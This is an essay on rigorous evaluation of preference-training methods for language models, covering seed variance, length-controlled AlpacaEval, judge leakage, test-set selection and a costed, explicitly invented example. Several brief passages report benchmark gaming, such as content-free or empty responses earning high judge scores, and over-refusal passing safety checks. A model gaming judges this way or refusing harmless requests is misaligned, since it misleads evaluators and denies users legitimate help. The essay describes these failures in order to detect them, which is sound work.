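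Preference training often seems more stable, but not always. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds for ordinary DPO. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the standard deviation of the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 across three seeds was 1.4 points for SimPO and 0.5 for the new method. That study also lists the seed used during development separately from the three new ones, which is good practice because developers may have chosen settings that happened to work well with the original seed. The wider spread in Li's DPO runs is hard to interpret because of the seed bug.

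If σ is the standard deviation across seeds and each method has s seeds, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√( SE_paired² + 2σ²/s )

With a paired standard error of 1.6 points and σ = 1.4, the threshold for significance is 5.0 points with one seed per method, 3.9 with three and 3.4 with ten. In this formula, more seeds cannot lower it below 3.2 because the test has only 805 prompts. The formula slightly overestimates the threshold, since chance differences on individual prompts also contribute to σ.

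With three seeds, the estimate of σ is very uncertain. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) shows how to allow for this in an experiment on image questions. Trained with the same three seeds as the baseline, its new method scored 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points higher, an average gain of 3.15 with a standard error of 0.35. With only three differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.7. This covers variation in training but not in the choice of test questions.

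For methods that use small datasets, each seed should also draw a new set of pairs, as Kim and colleagues did in one test of SPA. If every run used the same lucky set, the result would look more reliable than it is.

### A costed example

Suppose a team has a rule for choosing which pairs to have labelled and wants to compare it with random selection. An 8-billion-parameter SFT model writes four responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and a language model labels the pairs. The team tests four methods:

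- DPO on random pairs
- DPO on pairs chosen by the new rule
- SFT on the chosen responses from the random pairs
- RLAIF, with a reward model trained on the random pairs

Each method gets budgets of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 60,000 labels, with three seeds per budget, making 48 runs in total. The smaller sets are subsets of the larger ones, and the three methods that use random pairs share their labels. The team therefore needs 60,000 random and 60,000 selected pairs per seed, or 360,000 in all. Labelling each pair in both orders takes 720,000 judge calls.

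Mahadik and colleagues used 169 processor-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback in nine DPO runs, and 86 to evaluate about ten checkpoints per run. This averages 18.8 processor-hours of training per run and about one per evaluation. The estimate below assumes that every full run takes as long as one of these, whatever its label budget, and that a processor-hour costs $3. For tuning, the team tries nine settings for each method at each budget and stops each run after 30% of training.

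| Item | Amount | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | 48 runs | 902 | $2,710 |
| Tuning | 144 runs, each 30% of full length | 812 | $2,440 |
| Evaluation | 192 models | 184 | $550 |
| Writing responses | 240,000 responses | 80 | $240 |
| Judge | 720,000 calls at $0.0011 | – | $790 |

The total cost is about $6,700, and tuning costs nearly as much as the final runs. If reinforcement learning took five times as long as DPO, the total would rise by about $5,100. SFT on the judge's own responses would add a few more runs. Human labels would cost $0.67 each, or about $240,000 for all 360,000, so a team using them would have to test smaller budgets.

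The main result should be the number of labels needed to reach a target set in advance. These win rates are invented averages over three seeds, and the starting model's win rate is 12%.

| Labels | DPO, random pairs | DPO, selected pairs | SFT on chosen | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| 4,000 | 19 | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| 16,000 | 25 | 28 | 19 | 27 |
| 60,000 | 29 | 30 | 20 | 31 |
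| **Labels to reach 24%** | 12,700 | 4,000 | Not reached | 8,000 |
| **Labels to reach 29%** | 60,000 | 31,000 | Not reached | 31,000 |

Values between budgets are interpolated on the assumption that the win rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels. DPO's win rate rises from 19% at 4,000 labels to 25% at 16,000. Since 24% is five-sixths of the way between them, DPO reaches it at 4,000 × 4^(5/6), or about 12,700 labels. DPO therefore needs 3.2 times as many labels as the new rule to reach 24%, and 1.9 times as many to reach 29%. RLAIF needs more labels than the new rule to reach 24% and about the same number to reach 29%.

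These ratios also need error bars. If σ is 1.4 points, an average over three seeds has a standard error of 0.8 points, which changes the number of labels needed to reach 24% by about 20% for each method. This error alone gives the 3.2-fold saving a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 5.4. To include variation between prompts, the team can resample both seeds and prompts with replacement, recalculate the curves, and see how much the ratio changes.

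## Checking a gain on more than one benchmark

A comparison that follows every step of the protocol can still mislead if it reports only one win rate. Suppose a method needs a third as many labels as DPO to reach a 24% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. That figure measures how often one judge prefers the model's responses on one set of prompts, but not whether the model still reasons, follows instructions and handles dangerous requests as well as before.

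### How chat benchmarks produce a score

The 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0 are fairly simple instructions that resemble what users typed into an early chat demo. The baseline is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each prompt, the judge compares the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a probability of 60% counts as 0.6 of a win.

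In MT-Bench, GPT-4 marks a model's answers from 1 to 10, without comparing them to a baseline, on 80 questions in eight areas. Each question has a follow-up. Good models' scores cluster near the top of this scale. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already averaged 9.14 in five of the eight areas, which left little room for improvement.

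Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions and, like AlpacaEval, uses a judge to compare the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. All three benchmarks normally use a judge from the GPT-4 family, so a gain on all of them may still reflect what that one family tends to rate highly.

### The length-controlled win rate

A model can easily raise its raw win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo won 23% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64% when asked for as much detail as possible.

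Their correction is a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. It models the tested model's chance of winning on a prompt as

σ( a + φ · tanh(d/s) + c )

Here a is the quality gap between the model and the baseline, and c allows for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, d is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d across prompts. The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, separately for each model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length soon stops adding much. Dubois and colleagues then set the middle term to zero, recalculate the chance of winning on every prompt, and average the results.

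For example, suppose a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and a and c add up to −0.4. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21) = 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4) = 40%.

The correction changed some models' scores substantially. The score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The score of a Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

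The correction covers only length, so a judge's bias towards lists or a confident tone still affects the score. It also removes credit for some real quality, because a response may be longer for a good reason, such as a necessary warning. The regression estimates φ from differences between prompts, so if preference training makes every response longer by about the same amount, it can hardly separate the effect of length from the model's quality. It also penalises large values of φ to stop developers from gaming the correction with cut-off responses. This penalty shifts some of the credit for length to quality.

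### A lead that depends on one benchmark

The ActiveUltraFeedback results show how much one benchmark can contribute to an average. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. GSM8K tests school mathematics, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The second-to-last column gives the mean without AlpacaEval 2.0.

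| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mean of four | Mean without AlpacaEval | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one (delta learning) | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
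| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, delta learning leads DRTS by 1.0 point, above the 0.8 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Without AlpacaEval, DRTS leads by 0.5 points, below that threshold. Over five seeds, DRTS averaged 7.1 on the remaining three benchmarks, slightly below delta learning's single run, so the two are best treated as tied on these three.

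The same thing happened when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more prompt collections. Averaged over all four collections, delta learning led DRTS by 3.3 points when the mean benchmark score included AlpacaEval and by about 0.2 when it didn't.

MaxMin's gain shrinks by the largest share, from 11.1 to 5.2 points, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from TruthfulQA. On GSM8K and IFEval alone, its average gain is 0.3 points, compared with 2.6 for random pairs. DRTS beats random pairs on every benchmark, but its lead shrinks from an average of 8.1 points across the four benchmarks to under 3 on GSM8K and IFEval.

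The last column shows how well a reward model trained on the same pairs does on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores better responses higher. Delta learning does far worse than random selection on this test. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model can probably predict such labels by recognising the larger model's style. Delta learning may therefore suit a team that uses DPO but not one that trains a reward model for RLAIF.

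RewardBench 2 scores don't reliably predict which model's labels will train a better chat model. A Skywork reward model scored 83.9% and the Qwen judge 74.4%, but in early experiments the Skywork model's labels produced much worse chat models. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned DRTS and DeltaUCB separately for DPO and for reward models, so the DPO and reward-model gains in the same table row may come from different sets of pairs.

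### Length and style after the correction

Length control reduces but does not remove the effect of prompting a model for longer answers. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 18% to 30% when it was instructed to be concise or detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a range of 23% to 29% for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model when only the requested length changed. That difference is larger than most of the gains from new preference methods.

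Prompts that don't mention length can also raise a win rate. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with ordinary DPO, then raised its length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 24.4% by asking it for responses "of score 10". Every model in a comparison should therefore get the same system prompt, or an equally well-tuned one. In an extreme case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports very high scores for responses with no useful content.

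### When the judge is related to the training data

A model trained on another language model's text or labels may pick up habits which that language model rewards when it acts as judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the trained copies against one another.

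The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's 60% of the time, and Gemini prefers its own student to GPT-4o's 60% of the time. Each student's win rate averages 50% across the two judges. The 60% each student gets from its own judge is a fifth higher than that average, so the score is 20%. In a symmetrical case like this one, the score equals the percentage-point change in a student's win rate when the judge changes, here from 60% to 40%.

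| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own responses | 23.6% |
| SFT on responses from a model trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| SFT on responses from a closely related model | 8.9% |
| SFT on responses from an older or newer series by the same developer | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's preference labels | 5.2% |

These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, so a shared origin doesn't always matter. Those two may simply have similar preferences.

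The DPO row is the most relevant to RLAIF. The judge only chose between responses, and the student picked up much less of its style than through SFT. Still, a shift of five points would be larger than many of the gains in earlier sections. Delta learning and SFT on a judge's responses carry more risk, because the student learns directly from text that a model related to the judge may have written.

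To find out what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses. With a newer version of Gemini as one of the judges, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic features, and to 9.8% when it removed formatting. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text is not an effective safeguard. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, which is another reason to include tests with definite answers.

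### Choosing on the test set

Developers often evaluate several checkpoints or settings on a benchmark and report the best score, which is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high. If the baseline is a single checkpoint, the comparison favours the new method by that amount.

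He et al. give an example using their method, APO, which moves the model a little further in the direction of the last update, by an amount α, in each round of iterative DPO. After the first round, values of α from 0.1 to 0.6 gave these length-controlled win rates.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 25.4 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 25.5 | 26.6 |

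The scores go up and down with no clear pattern, which suggests noise. He et al. used α = 0.3, the best of the six settings, which scored 2.9 points above α = 0. The average of the six is only 0.9 points above α = 0. After three rounds, APO led iterative DPO by 1.8 points, less than half the spread between the settings in the table. In their favour, He et al. kept α at 0.3 in the second round, although 0.6 scored higher there.

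The same effect may explain why DRTS's mean gain fell from 12.7 points to 11.4 over five seeds. Melikidze and colleagues chose from 12 combinations of settings, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points. If all 12 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be about 1.0 point too high by chance.

### Old baselines

A fixed baseline keeps scores comparable over the years, but it becomes less useful as models improve. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with ξ-DPO already beat GPT-4 Turbo in three quarters of AlpacaEval comparisons. The next table shows the effect of an improvement that multiplies the odds of winning by 4/3, at three starting points.

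| Win rate before | Win rate after | Change in points | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 92.3% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 97% | 97.7% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The same improvement is obvious in the first row but barely larger than the error in the last row. Improvements are also hard to distinguish from error for very weak models, at the other end of the scale.

One remedy is to compare the new model directly with the DPO model, so that the win rate starts near 50%. This is also the comparison the team cares about. Another is to choose a stronger baseline. The regression by Dubois and colleagues can predict a model's win rate against any other model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but small differences still need new judgements.

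### When chat scores and other tests disagree

Two benchmarks moved in opposite directions in an older example, He and colleagues' own run of iterative DPO. The run started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and had three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, with PairRM as the judge. The last column is calculated from the other MT-Bench averages.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Characters per response | MT-Bench, all areas | Five general areas | Mathematics, coding and reasoning |
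|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.11 | 1,676 | 7.64 | 9.14 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 25.35 | 2,369 | 7.63 | 9.31 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 26.92 | 2,529 | 7.52 | 9.17 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 29.95 | 2,736 | 7.43 | 9.14 | 4.6 |

The AlpacaEval win rate rose by almost 13 points, while the MT-Bench average fell in every round. Scores in the five general areas of MT-Bench ended where they began, and the whole loss came from mathematics, coding and reasoning. Those three areas have only about 30 questions in total, so the fall could be partly due to chance. But the large improvement on AlpacaEval does not appear on MT-Bench. He et al. point out that the prompts were not designed for mathematics or code, and that PairRM tends to choose longer responses.

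Zhang and colleagues report a newer case with a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B. They trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback and also tried their own method, which puts a target score in each prompt. Their method turns each preference pair into two training examples, one with the chosen response's score as the target and the other with the rejected response's score as the target and the preference label reversed. At test time, they set the target score to 10.

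| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 37.6 | 8.54 | 42.8 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 50.7 | 35.0 | 8.54 | 35.8 |
| Target scores, half of the prompts | 53.1 | 43.7 | 8.66 | 41.3 |
| Target scores, all prompts | 59.3 | 54.6 | 8.59 | 43.9 |

Ordinary DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 1.5 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven. The average over six academic tests rose from 58.0 to 59.2. A team that looked only at AlpacaEval and the academic tests would have missed the loss on harder chat questions.

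In the third row, training on half of the prompts beats DPO trained on all of them in every column, which could support a claim of data efficiency. But on Arena-Hard the result is still below that of the model before preference training. A comparison with DPO alone would not show this.

### The argument from human preference

Defenders of chat benchmarks reply that the scores agree with people's judgements, and there is good evidence for this. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval was validated against 20,000 human annotations. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Li and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard and the Arena's ranking on hard prompts.

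But the AlpacaEval figure is a correlation across 38 different models, and the leaderboard ranges from models that win 2% of comparisons to GPT-4 Turbo at 50%. Getting the order right is easy when the differences are that large. Suppose the true quality of the models has a standard deviation of 13 points, and the benchmark's error has one of 2.5. The correlation is then

13 / √(13² + 2.5²) = 0.98

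Suppose several versions of one model, trained with different preference methods, have true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points. With the same error, the correlation falls to 2 / √(2² + 2.5²) = 0.62. If quality and error are normally distributed, the benchmark would rank two of the 38 models correctly 94% of the time, but two versions of the same model only 71% of the time.

This may be too pessimistic, because versions of one model respond in many of the same ways, so some of the benchmark's error cancels out when they are compared. How much cancels depends on what the training changed. A difference in win rates is fairly trustworthy if the two methods produce responses of similar length and style, but if one of them adds a thousand characters per response, as iterative DPO did, the benchmark's errors no longer affect both methods equally.

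Agreement on single comparisons is also much lower than agreement on rankings. He and colleagues cite 68% agreement between AlpacaEval's judge and human annotators, and Melikidze and colleagues measured 63% for their Qwen judge. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes random disagreement but leaves any consistent bias. People have biases too, and Dubois and colleagues warn that Arena visitors may reward surface features over accuracy.

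AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, advises against using the benchmark in place of human evaluation for important decisions such as releasing a model. It adds that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy and that the benchmark does not measure risks.

### A minimum set of checks

A team should run these checks on the starting model, the DPO model and the new one.

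| Check | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Two chat benchmarks, with judges from different developers that played no part in training | A gain that depends on one judge's taste |
| Exact instructions that a program can mark, as in IFEval | A model that writes pleasing answers but ignores the requested format, as MaxMin's loss suggests |
| Reasoning in several subjects | Damage to abilities that the preference data did not cover |
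| Factual questions with known answers | Confident inventions that a chat judge did not notice |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Unsafe answers, and refusals of reasonable requests |
| Average response length | A gain that comes partly from longer answers |
| A small blind comparison by people | Whether users would notice the improvement |

The reasoning tests should include some unrelated to the training data. A tie on those tests may mean little, though, since the loss functions in the OXRL study hardly differed in performance outside school mathematics. TruthfulQA is too narrow to be the only test of factual accuracy. It covers misconceptions, and a model can score higher on it by becoming more cautious without knowing more.

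The safety check needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful requests but is useless for the harmless ones. This over-refusal is a real danger with a narrow judge. The Gemma model's win rate, for example, rose above 70% while it returned empty responses.

A team should report each benchmark's result separately, because an average can hide a loss on one benchmark behind a large gain on another. Before training, it can decide how large a loss it will accept on each benchmark, allowing for sampling error. It should also work out how many labels the method needs to match DPO on each benchmark, since the method might reach DPO's AlpacaEval score with a tenth of the labels but never reach DPO's score on instruction following.

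For the human comparison, raters see the new model's response beside the DPO model's, in random order and without model names. With 300 prompts and one rater each, the standard error is 2.9 points near a win rate of 50%, so the test will reliably detect a true win rate of about 58%. At $0.67 per comparison, this costs roughly $200. With 1,000 prompts, the test would cost $670 and detect a win rate of about 54%. The raters should be people who will use the model, particularly in a specialised field, where a general rater may miss the same errors as the judge.
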